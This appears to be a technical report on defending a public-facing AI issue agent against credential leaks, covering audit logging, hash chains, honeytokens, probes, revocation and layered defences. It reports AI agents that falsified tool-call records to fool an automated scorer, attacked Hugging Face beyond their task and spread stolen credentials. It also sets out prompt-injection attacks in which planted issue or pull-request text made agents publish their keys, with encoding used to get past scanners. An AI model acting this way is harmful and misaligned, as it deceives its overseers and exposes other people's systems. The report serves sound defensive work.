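An agent's account of a run is poor evidence, because planted text that controls the agent may also control what it writes about itself, so the components around the agent should keep the records. GitHub logs network destinations at its firewall, authenticated requests and model call details at its API proxy, and tool calls at its gateway. It also logs sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reading an environment variable.

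The issue agent's maintainers could divide the work like this.

| Component | What it records | What the maintainers can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model proxy | Time, model, size of each request and reply, and the tool calls that the model proposed | Whether the model chose an action |
| Tool gateway | Tool, arguments, which records it returned, and the name of the credential it used | Which crash reports the agent read |
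| Firewall | Destination, method, amount of data, and whether it allowed the request | Whether data left by another route |
| Publisher | Draft, result of each check, any reviewer's decision, and the address of the post | What became public, and which checks it passed |

Each component should also log what it refuses, because a blocked connection may be the earliest sign of a planted instruction.

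To match these records, the maintainers need an identifier that every component adds to its entries. The program that starts the run should choose it. If the agent could choose, it could file its actions under somebody else's run. The publisher's entry for one comment might look like this:

```
{
  "run": "issue-482-run-3",
  "event": 17,
  "follows": [9, 14],
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:22.310Z",
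  "recorded_by": "publisher",
  "action": "add_comment",
  "credential_name": "posting-token",
  "draft_fingerprint": "7d1f52c8",
  "checks": "all passed",
  "post": "comment-9051"
}
```

Event 9 is the gateway's record of the agent reading a crash report, and event 14 is the model proxy's record of the reply that proposed the comment. An investigator can therefore trace the public comment back to that reply and the crash report. The entry contains the credential's name but never its value. If the posting token leaks, the maintainers can search for its name to list every run that used it.

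These links show what was in the model's context window before it wrote the comment, but not which passage influenced it, so someone still has to read the issue and look for planted text.

A missing entry is harder to notice than a suspicious one. In 2025, Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's documents, could summarise a file without leaving the usual audit entry if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the fault that August. Copilot should have logged every file it read, whether or not its answer included a link. The issue agent's gateway can avoid this fault by writing the entry before it returns a crash report, and refusing the request if it can't write one.

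### Making alterations visible

Someone who breaks into the project's systems may try to remove the evidence. The maintainers can't always prevent that, but they can make it detectable.

1. Each component sends its entry to a separate storage service as the event happens. The service is outside the agent's reach, and the component's credential lets it add entries but not change or delete them.
2. The service joins the new entry to the previous entry's hash and calculates a hash of the result.
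3. It stores that hash beside the new entry.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to a place that its own administrators can't alter.

Steps 2 and 3 create a hash chain in which hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || entryᵢ). H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end.

A toy hash chain can be checked by hand. Suppose three log entries, 12, 40 and 05, record how many crash reports the agent read in successive runs. Each new hash is calculated by writing the previous hash in front of the new entry, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The chain starts from 00, so the first hash is 12, and the second is the remainder of 1240 divided by 97, which is 76. An intruder then changes 40 to 01 to hide that the agent read too many reports in the second run.

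| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Altered value | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 40 | 76 | 01 | 37 |
| 3 | 05 | 39 | 05 | 19 |

Recalculating the chain gives 37 for the second entry, but the stored hash is 76. If the intruder replaces the 76 with 37, the third hash no longer matches. The toy hash has only 97 possible values, so the intruder could easily find a false entry that also gives 76. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which makes that search infeasible.

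An intruder who controls the storage service can simply recalculate every later hash as well, which produces a consistent chain ending in 19. The maintainers can detect the change only if they kept a copy of the original final hash, 39, as a checkpoint where the intruder couldn't reach it. The checkpoint also lets them detect the deletion of the last few entries, since a shortened chain is still consistent. Entries added after the latest checkpoint aren't protected, so hourly checkpoints leave up to an hour of the log open to rewriting.

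*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect log entries made before an attacker captures the machine that holds them. The attacker can't read those entries, or alter or destroy them undetected. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An attacker who captures the machine gets the current key but can't calculate earlier keys from it. The method relies on a separate trusted machine, which keeps the starting key and can recalculate the whole series.

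The organisation that runs the log may be dishonest. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a system in which independent auditors challenge the logger to prove that specific entries are still present and that the log is consistent with what the auditors saw earlier. With a plain chain, an auditor has to recalculate every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach's history tree combines hashes in pairs, then pairs of pairs, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about twenty hashes. In benchmarks, their system logged more than 1,750 events a second and handled over 8,000 audits a second. According to *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014), Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates, uses this kind of tree. The issue agent writes few enough entries for a plain chain, provided that somebody compares it with the checkpoints.

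### What investigators learned from agents' records

A hash chain preserves false log entries as well as true ones, which matters when an agent can interfere with the software that records its actions. Some agents did this in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. The two companies had different records of the attack, and investigators drew different conclusions from them.

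According to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from between 9 and 13 July. It called the intruder "the agent" and believed that the purpose of the attack was to steal the solutions to a test. The intruder had used an outside sandbox as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent logs left there. It matched these with its own platform logs and used an openly available language model to help decrypt commands. It could then establish how the intruder got in, and that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

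METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used records held by OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

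Hugging Face's reconstruction of the agents' actions was detailed, but it left the number of agents and their purpose unclear. The agents' messages and written reasoning provided much of that missing information. Written reasoning may leave out what actually drove a model's decision, but METR could compare it with the agents' actions and their messages to each other.

The records had gaps:

- OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed approximate ones and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
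- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.
- Agents gained administrator rights over the system that held the board before OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out. Regular outside checkpoints would have allowed it to check everything up to the last one.

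The most worrying gap was that at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript recorded one command while the machine ran another. The agents could do this because they had access to the software that executed the commands. They wanted to fool the automated scorer. The falsifications that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. Some agents also noticed that they could edit log files inside their own containers and correctly concluded that those files weren't the authoritative record.

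Separate records at the firewall and the gateway would make such a falsification easier to find. If the transcript shows a command that prints one word but the firewall recorded an upload at that moment, one of the two records is wrong. Comparing them requires accurate timestamps on every entry, so the sample entry above includes milliseconds.

Because there was so much material, the investigators used AI agents to read the transcripts, which accounted for most of the roughly $400,000 worth of API credits they used. These analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One failed to say that a code change proposed with stolen credentials and an innocent description was malicious. A project that has a model review its logs should expect the same weakness, especially when the logs contain planted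 text.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July.

### Logs that leak

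A log that records everything will also record secrets. In March 2025, an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 GitHub repositories used in their automated jobs. The altered version searched the job's memory for secrets and printed them in the build log. It also encoded them twice, which defeated GitHub's log masking. Anyone could read a public repository's build logs, so the attacker didn't need to send the secrets to a server.

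The issue agent could cause a smaller version of this without an attacker. Suppose a failed login returns an error containing the database password, the agent includes the password in a draft, and the publisher blocks the draft. The password stays out of the public comment, but it is now in the gateway's record of the error, the model proxy's record of the next request and the publisher's record of the blocked draft. If any of these records goes into a public workflow log, the password becomes public.

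Alerts can spread a leaked credential further. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 28 per cent of the incidents it found in organisations' internal systems occurred entirely outside code repositories, in places such as Slack and Jira. It rated 56.7 per cent of these as critical, compared with 43.7 per cent of incidents found only in code, and notes that people often share such secrets while dealing with an urgent fault. An alert about the issue agent should therefore name the credential and link to the log entry, without quoting the text that triggered the alert.

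### Full records and redacted ones

An audit log that keeps everything gives attackers another place to steal credentials from, but if the maintainers remove too much, they can't work out what leaked. Combining several measures can reduce this conflict.

The logging system can replace each secret that the filter recognises with a keyed hash. The same secret always produces the same hash, so an investigator can find every run in which it appeared. But the filter will miss some secrets, for the same reasons that a filter on comments does, so the redacted log still has to stay private.

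The full text can go into a separate, encrypted store. The main log then keeps a hash of the encrypted text, and the hash chain covers that hash. If each run has its own encryption key, the maintainers can delete the key when they no longer need that run's text. This makes the text unreadable but leaves the chain intact, whereas deleting text from an ordinary chained log would look like tampering.

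Few people should have access to the full store, and it should record every access. The agent should have none, since a planted instruction could otherwise make it retrieve the logs of earlier runs. METR's investigation restricted access in a similar way. The investigators read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI let them publish no more than thirty excerpts of the raw reasoning, although its reason was to protect intellectual property.

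### Honeytokens

A honeytoken can give maintainers a reason to open the log. For example, they might leave a fake database password in a configuration file that the agent doesn't need to read. If the password appears in a draft, the publisher refuses the draft and raises an alert. If anyone tries to log in with it, the database also raises an alert.

An alert triggered by a login doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the password, because a thief who finds it encoded in Base64 or split across three comments has to reconstruct it before trying it. However, the alert comes only after publication, and the thief may already have real data from the same run.

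A thief who can recognise the fakes will avoid them. Chauhan and Revankar generate theirs from statistics on which characters follow which in real credentials of the same format. They add random noise to the counts, so that no single real credential has much influence on the fakes. Their estimate of the chance of detection assumes that an attacker picks one credential at random from those the model can see:

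P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials, k is the number of honeytokens, and β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked honeytoken. In their small test, β was 0.01. If the issue agent could see its three real credentials and three fakes, the chance of detecting a leak would be 3/6 × 0.99, or about 50 per cent. Nine fakes would raise it to about 74 per cent. If all the real credentials are behind a proxy, m is zero and the chance is 99 per cent, because any credential the agent can find is a fake.

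The estimate fails if something in the agent's context shows which credential works, such as a tool description that mentions one of them. It also covers only attacks that take a whole credential. Scanning the output for honeytokens detected 30 per cent of attacks in a mixture of public prompt-injection tests, with no false alarms. A honeytoken baseline detected 6 per cent of the researchers' own set of slow leaks.

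### Activation probes and leakage budgets

The same researchers tried to detect an attack before the model writes anything. Their probe reads activations in the last quarter of the model's layers, at the end of the prompt. Activations there can reflect both the password and a request that comes after it. Those at the password itself can't reflect the later request, because a model of this kind processes each token using only the text before it.

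For each layer, the probe measures how far the activations are from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts:

d = √( Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / (σⱼ² + 0.001) )

In this formula, zⱼ is the current value of feature j, μⱼ is its average on the harmless prompts and σⱼ² is its variance. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to features that vary little. A small classifier with 9,473 parameters combines the layers' distances into one score.

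The table gives the results on the public tests, with false alarms measured on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| System | Attacks detected | False alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeytoken scan alone | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| All parts except the probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| All parts | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The third row is hard to explain because, without the probe, the system consists mainly of the honeytoken scan and a monitor for slow leaks, which isn't designed to catch an attack in a single turn. Chauhan and Revankar don't say how the two together detected 71 per cent.

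At twenty runs a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.8 per cent means about one false alarm every three days. The issue agent's maintainers could handle that if each alarm only sent a draft to a reviewer, but it would be too frequent if each alarm shut the agent down.

The prototype needs access to the model's activations, and the researchers report a "severe structural blind spot" for credentials in the arguments of tool calls. This matters for staged publishing, where the agent proposes every comment through a tool call.

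To catch slow leaks, the researchers built a monitor that uses a trained model to compare each reply with the real secret and 16 decoys. The model scores, in bits, how much better the reply fits the real secret than the decoys. The monitor adds up these scores over the conversation. When the total reaches 90 per cent of a fixed budget, it removes suspicious parts of the reply, and at 100 per cent it blocks the reply. With a budget of ten bits, it detected leaks in 90 per cent of the 50 invented conversations, at turn nine on average, and blocked nothing by mistake. Because the test was so small, the percentage of similar attacks detected could plausibly range from the high 70s to the mid 90s.

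More than ten bits can leak before the total reaches the ten-bit budget, because the score tends to underestimate leakage and no single reply can score more than log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits, even if it contains the whole password. Most of the attacks the prototype missed were short conversations that ended before the total got high enough. The prototype also starts again from zero in each conversation, so a stranger could reset the total by opening another issue. The maintainers would have to keep one total for each secret across all runs, as they would for a filter that looks for pieces of a password.

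### Revoking a leaked credential

A thief can use a publicly leaked credential until it expires or the maintainers notice the leak and revoke it, whichever comes first. If a token would expire in fifty minutes, but an alert goes out two minutes after the leak and the software revokes the token a minute later, the thief has three minutes to use it.

Three minutes may still be too long. The Gheist tool sometimes went through several stolen GitHub tokens in minutes. On the morning of 10 July, during the Hugging Face incident, one agent found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board. METR reports that other agents spent the rest of that day trying to get access to private datasets.

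Many owners leave leaked credentials active for years. GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked when it found them on public GitHub in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026, so their owners had evidently never revoked them. Of those it found in 2025, 77 per cent still worked, according to GitGuardian's summary of the report. The company estimates that about 10 per cent of valid secrets have little potential for harm.

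People delete the public copy of a leaked credential much more often than they revoke the credential. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 working credentials, which had been public for 12 months on average. They notified the owners and checked the results daily for two weeks, then once more after about six months.

| | Before notice | After 14 days | After 172 days |
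|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials still on the websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Credentials that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

The totals in the first column differ, probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks. Within two weeks, owners had removed half the credentials but revoked only 26 per cent. Some credentials later reappeared on the websites, probably by accident. Demir and colleagues consider removing a credential without revoking it only a partial fix.

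GitGuardian attributes the delay to nobody knowing what revoking a credential will break. The same credential may be in build systems, several repositories and container images, all of which could stop working. The issue agent's maintainers can avoid this by keeping each credential only in the proxy or tool that uses it. They can then rotate it (issue a replacement and revoke the original) by changing one setting. They should practise this before a leak, because anything still using a forgotten second copy will fail and reveal it.

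Demir and colleagues note that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure respond to the public exposure of a key by disabling it automatically, notifying its owner, or both. The maintainers can't rely on this for a database password, which no outside service would recognise, so their own monitor has to trigger a password change.

Automatic revocation lets anyone who can make the agent repeat a honeytoken cancel the agent's credentials and stop it from answering issues. A few hours without replies is acceptable for a tool that answers bug reports. But if the agent shares a database password with the project's main product, revoking that password would also take the product's users offline, which is another reason to give the agent its own password.

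After revoking the password, the maintainers have to find out whether anybody used it. They can take the time of publication from the publisher's log and the time of revocation from the database, then look for logins between those times that don't match an entry in the tool gateway's log. If the database keeps no record of logins, they have to assume that somebody copied everything the password gave access to.

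## Whether the layers fail separately or together

A password leaks from the issue agent only when every layer that could have stopped it fails in the same run. Layers that each fail occasionally can still give good protection if they fail on different attacks, but their number doesn't matter if one attack gets past them all.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose two layers check the same leak attempts. The first misses a share p of them and the second misses a share q. If the misses are unrelated, both layers miss a share pq. In general,

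P(both fail) = pq + r √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where r is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 when a failure of one layer makes a failure of the other no more likely, and 1 when they always fail together. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, so the second term is the covariance, the amount by which the joint failure rate differs from pq.

The table assumes that each layer misses one attempt in ten.

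| Correlation | Both layers fail | Second layer fails when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer catches fewer than half of the attempts that the first one missed, although it catches 90 per cent of all attempts. To bring the share of attempts that both layers miss back to 1 per cent at the same correlation, the maintainers would have to cut each layer's failure rate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

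Adding layers helps little when their failures have a common cause. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts exploit a fault that disables every layer, and each layer independently misses about 5.3 per cent of the rest. Each layer then misses 10 per cent of all attempts, two layers together let through 5.3 per cent, and three let through 5.0 per cent. If each layer still missed 10 per cent but all the failures were independent, adding the third layer would cut the rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

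Apiiro's study of passwords in Claude Code's settings files is one of the few published results that allow an estimate of r. Of 1,122 files with a real secret, gitleaks missed 558 and TruffleHog missed 479. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 238 of the same files. They both missed 215, which gives r ≈ −0.08, so the two scanners failed almost independently and it was worth running both. But these were accidental leaks, and an attacker who disguised the password could get past both scanners.

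### An attacker who can choose

A failure rate is an average over some set of attempts, but an attacker doesn't choose attempts at random. If there are 100 ways to get a password out of the issue agent, a filter might miss ten and a firewall ten, with only one missed by both. A method picked at random would then succeed 1 per cent of the time, and the correlation between the two layers' failures would be 0, but an attacker who knew the method that both miss would succeed every time.

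If one of 100 methods works, an attacker who doesn't know which can keep opening issues to try each in turn, and is certain to succeed within 100 attempts. If each attempt instead had an independent 1 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Average rates are still useful for accidental leaks, because an agent that pastes an error message into a comment isn't looking for a gap in the defenses. For deliberate attacks, the maintainers need to find out whether any single method gets past every layer.

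### Two agents that published their own keys

*Comment and Control* (2026), by the security researcher Aonan Guan, describes attacks on three widely used agents that work on GitHub. Guan found the first flaw himself, then tested the other two agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In each case, an outsider's text made the agent collect credentials and publish them on GitHub, so the attacker needed no server.

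The first agent was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. The software copied each pull request's title straight into the agent's prompt, didn't restrict the agent's tools, and passed on all of its own environment variables. Guan planted instructions in a title, and the agent looked up an Anthropic key and a GitHub token and reported them as a security finding, which the software posted as a comment. The design relied on the agent doing nothing but reviewing code. It would have prevented the leak if the agent had had no command-line tool and the credentials had been behind a proxy.

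The same credentials appeared in the workflow log, where maintainers seldom look. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, adds that an attacker could then restore an innocent title, close the pull request and delete the agent's comment. Maintainers who relied on the pull request page as their record would find little there, which is a reason to keep the publisher's log elsewhere.

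Like the issue agent, Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to issues. Guan and colleagues opened an issue and added comments containing text disguised as a trusted part of the prompt, and the agent posted its own Gemini key in a public comment. The design relied on the model to follow its safety instructions rather than a stranger's imitation of them. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests why that is unreliable. If a proxy had held the model key, the agent would have had no key to post.

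These were demonstrations, and Guan gives no success rates. Not every project that used the tools was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks. The attack through a title could work only on projects that had chosen to share secrets with those pull requests.

### Three layers that failed in one chain

GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection. When somebody assigns it an issue, it writes code and opens a pull request. Guan hid instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, so the user who assigned it saw only a harmless request. The agent then copied the environment variables of the processes on its machine into a file, encoded it and included it in the pull request. The attacker could download the 158 KB file, which contained four credentials.

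GitHub had put three layers of software in the way, in addition to the model's own safeguards.

| Layer | What it did | Assumption that failed | Design that would have held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment filtering | Removed credentials from the environment of the agent's commands | A command can read only its own environment | Credentials in a separate container, out of sight of the agent's processes |
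| Secret scanning | Searched the proposed changes for known token prefixes | A leaked token keeps its usual form | A rule that refuses encoded text unless the scanner can decode and check it |
| Firewall | Blocked connections to sites that were not on an allowlist | Data sent to GitHub is safe there | A private buffer, with a check of the file before a separate program publishes it |

The filter left the credentials in the agent's parent process and in a tool server, where the agent's commands could read them. If the issue agent's launcher kept the database password, that agent's commands could read it in the same way.

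Each of the three layers failed because of a different gap, and the attacker exploited those gaps in order with one set of planted instructions. Someone measuring failures in ordinary accidents might have concluded that the layers were almost independent.

Any one of the designs in the last column would have stopped this attack, but some would work better than others against a different one. An attacker could replace the encoding with a code made of ordinary words, and a reviewer could miss a suspicious file. A separate container doesn't depend on predicting the disguise, because the agent can't encode a credential it can't read.

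### What the companies changed

Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command he had used to list processes and expanded its security guidance. In the guidance Lyons quotes, Anthropic states that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. Guan points out that the agent could get the same information another way. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix, so whether the changed tool is still exploitable remains untested.

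Google paid $1,337 and added more safety instructions to the prompt, according to SecurityWeek. The agent's tools stayed the same. Better-worded instructions may make the attack fail more often, but they still rely on the model to make the same judgement it had already got wrong.

GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then reverse-engineered the agent's published code and showed that the filter existed to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and described the exposure as an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict. Lyons reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or a CVE, the standard public identifier for a flaw. Projects that had pinned their software to an older version might never have learned of the risk.

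According to its documentation, GitHub now defends against this kind of attack by removing HTML comments before the model reads an issue, hiding comments by people without write access from the agent, and letting the agent push changes to only one branch. These measures should defeat the hidden text in Guan's attack. A visible instruction could still get through if a maintainer assigned the issue to the agent without reading it closely, and none of the measures changes which processes hold credentials.

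The firewall always permits the GitHub addresses that Copilot needs. GitHub states that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, not the tool servers. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that customers should not treat it as comprehensive protection.

### New routes after each patch

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Expert Insights reports that he tested each agent on its maker's own repository with default settings, so the companies couldn't blame a customer's configuration.

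Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. The first got past 23 checks on commands because the checks treated one option as harmless text, but the program that received it used it as the location of another program to run. The last allowed the leak through Hugging Face's download counters.

Google's Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it started, but those commands could still read the parent process's secrets. Copilot's filter had failed in the same way. Google gave the Gemini CLI flaw the maximum severity of 10 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust.

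OpenAI's Codex worked in two passes that shared a folder. An attacker could get the first pass to write instructions into a file there, and the second, which had more privileges, loaded them as trusted. OpenAI split the passes into isolated jobs. In each of the three products, one component marked something as safe and a later component relied on that mark to take a more powerful action. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the researchers concluded the cause was hidden trust assumptions in the software around the models, not isolated mistakes.

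Microsoft (2026) found another weakness in the same Anthropic product, which could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted material from GitHub. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* describes a researcher who bypassed the product's permission check by registering a bot account, then used planted text to steal tokens that allowed changes to repositories. Anthropic fixed that flaw within four days.

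Researchers publish the attacks that work, so these reports don't show how many attempts the patches stopped. They do show that a project could install each patch promptly and still be exposed to the next attack, because the agent still read strangers' text in a place where it could reach secrets. OpenAI's separate jobs removed a shared folder, which protects against more than the one attack that prompted the change, whereas blocking a single command does not.

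### What the layers share

Layers tend to fail together when they depend on the same component or assumption. For an agent that posts publicly, there are at least five such dependencies that the layers might share.

The layers may fail together if the agent, its tool server and its output filter run under one user account, because a planted command may then be able to both read the server's credentials and change the filter's settings. Running them in separate containers guards against this.

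Several layers may also search the same text for the same strings. The publisher's filter, the program that redacts the logs and the monitor that looks for honeytokens in drafts could all miss a password for the same reason, such as an unfamiliar encoding. An alert on a honeytoken login doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on searching text.

The firewall and the publisher can fail together if they allow the same domains. If the maintainers copy the firewall's allowlist into the publisher's list of permitted links, an outsider's page on one of those sites passes both checks. The publisher therefore needs its own, stricter list.

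One model may act as both agent and reviewer, as in GitHub's threat-detection job, so the same planted text can mislead it twice. Copilot code review also checks the GitHub Copilot agent's code by default. The AI Now Institute demonstrated a related danger, in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI were asked to assess the security of other people's code and text in that code led them to run malicious programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports the researchers' argument that an attacker has to convince only the AI, and not a person, that the code is safe. A reviewer model from a different company might make different mistakes, but it would still read the attacker's text.

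The fifth is an administrator's account. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), an organisation's administrators can turn the agent's firewall on or off for all of its repositories at once. This makes it easy to set a safe default, but anyone who steals an administrator's account can remove the protection from every repository. If the same account also controls the publishing rules and the audit log, the thief can switch off the checks and delete the record of doing so. The issue agent's maintainers can put a different person in charge of the log and require two people to approve changes to the rules.

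### Which layer covers which leak

The table compares eight ways the issue agent could leak data with the seven layers. It applies to a setup where the proxy holds all three credentials and the database view contains nothing private. The firewall blocks direct writes to the platform, the publisher sends risky drafts to a maintainer, and the filter checks each draft for the project's credentials and their common encodings.

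"Stops" means the layer closes the route if it works as designed. "Reduces" means it makes the leak less likely or less harmful, and "records" means it only leaves evidence. Each mark describes the layer acting alone.

| Leak route | Scoping | Proxy | Egress control | Staged publishing | Redaction | Monitoring | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment with the password as stored | reduces | stops | no effect | reduces | stops | reduces | records |
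| Comment with the password encoded or split | reduces | stops | no effect | reduces | reduces | reduces | records |
| Comment quoting a database error that contains the password | reduces | reduces | no effect | reduces | stops | reduces | records |
| Web request that takes the password to an unknown server | reduces | stops | stops | no effect | no effect | reduces | records |
| Password spelled out through visits to a permitted site | reduces | stops | reduces | no effect | no effect | reduces | records |
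| Comment that paraphrases a private crash report | stops | no effect | no effect | reduces | no effect | no effect | records |
| Crash report posted through a forgotten git login | stops | no effect | stops | no effect | no effect | no effect | records |
| Malicious release of the proxy software | reduces | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | reduces | records |

The marks are judgements, and another project's would differ. For instance, an agent that needs private crash logs to do its job would have "reduces" in the first column where this one has "stops".

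The proxy stops four of the eight routes, more than any other layer, but it doesn't protect private data that the agent has permission to read, which is the kind GitLost leaked. Scoping closes both crash report routes. Nothing stops a malicious release of the proxy, so the maintainers have to limit what each credential allows and be ready to replace them all.

Four routes each have only one layer rated "stops". If a maintainer puts the database password back into the agent's container to fix an urgent fault, nothing else reliably prevents the agent from posting it in encoded form or spelling it out through a permitted site. A backup would add most on these four routes. The maintainers could add one against encoded passwords by limiting the agent to fixed replies.

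A row with two "stops" needs a further check, because both layers may fail from the same cause. For example, the proxy and the firewall both stop a password from reaching an unknown server, but if they run in one container, a single flaw could disable both.

### Switching off one layer at a time

The maintainers can test the table instead of trusting it. A test with every layer on reveals little about most of them, because the first layer to stop a leak hides what the rest would have done. If the proxy keeps the password away from the agent, for example, the test doesn't show whether the filter would have recognised it. Kenney and colleagues' 16 successful probes tested a vault in this way and didn't show what would happen if the vault failed. Lan and colleagues tested their defences one by one and then all together, which shows what each can do alone but not which of them the full set depends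 on.

A layer-removal test could go as follows.

1. The maintainers build a private copy of the system, with fake credentials that open only a test database.
2. They write one test for each route. A short script replaces the model's decision with a fixed harmful action, such as proposing a comment with the fake password in it.
3. They run every test with all the layers on and note which layer stopped each leak.
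4. They switch off one layer, run every test again, and switch it back on before removing the next. Switching off the proxy means putting the fake password in the agent's container, and switching off scoping means giving the credentials broad permissions.
5. They compare the results with the table.

The script simulates a compromised reasoning step, so the maintainers don't have to write a working prompt injection. The simulation also makes the result repeatable, whereas a test that depended on misleading the model might pass only because the model happened to refuse on that run.

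A leak route that opens when one layer is turned off depends on that layer, while a route that stays closed whichever single layer is off has a backup. Testing eight routes with all seven layers on, and then with each layer off in turn, takes 64 runs. Testing them against all 2⁷ = 128 possible configurations takes 1,024 runs, which is practical for short scripts.

The maintainers should also disable what the layers share. They can stop the machine that runs both the proxy and the firewall, or log in as the administrator and see how many protections that one account can remove. To test the audit log, they can give it to someone who didn't see the run and ask what leaked. If that person can't tell, the "records" column is wrong.

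These tests cover only the routes that somebody thought of. Nobody at GitHub or Anthropic would have listed download counters on another company's site as a route before a researcher used them. An outsider who knows the design and has time to attack it may find a missing row, which the maintainers should add before rerunning the tests. They should also rerun them after any update to the agent, since new versions can change the defaults.

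### Complexity and false confidence

Critics of layered defence object that each layer adds software with its own settings and flaws. In the malicious release of LiteLLM, a component meant to protect keys stole them. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) describes an attack called GhostJacking, in which a web firewall blocked a malicious request but logged its text, and an agent that later reviewed the log followed the instructions planted there. The attack would not have been possible without the firewall's log. Adversa reports a 90 per cent success rate against Claude Code, but it sells AI security products, so the figure warrants some caution.

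Layers can also make people careless. A maintainer who sees an environment filter, a secret scanner and a firewall may decide it is safe to leave powerful tokens on the machine. Copilot published its credentials with all three in place. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025) told a Black Hat audience that "every guardrail can and will be bypassed", and argued that a language model should be trusted only as much as its least trusted input. On that view, adding a second guardrail of the same kind doesn't make the model more trustworthy.

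Deployers are usually told that no single layer is enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points them to sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs, and audit logs where appropriate. The forum is an industry body, and its advice shows what companies consider good practice, not how much each measure helps. In the table, no column has "stops" in every row. A project that relied on the proxy alone, for example, would have no protection against a leaked crash report, and even the proxy and scoping together leave two routes open.

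The objection holds for layers that repeat an assumption, but not for layers that cover different routes. Having a model review its own drafts adds cost and delay, and the text that misled it the first time may mislead it again. A firewall that blocks direct writes closes a route that bypasses the publisher. Maintainers can use the removal test to decide which layers to keep. If switching off a layer changes no result, and the layer isn't there to catch accidents or keep records, they can probably remove it and spend the time on a route that has no backup.
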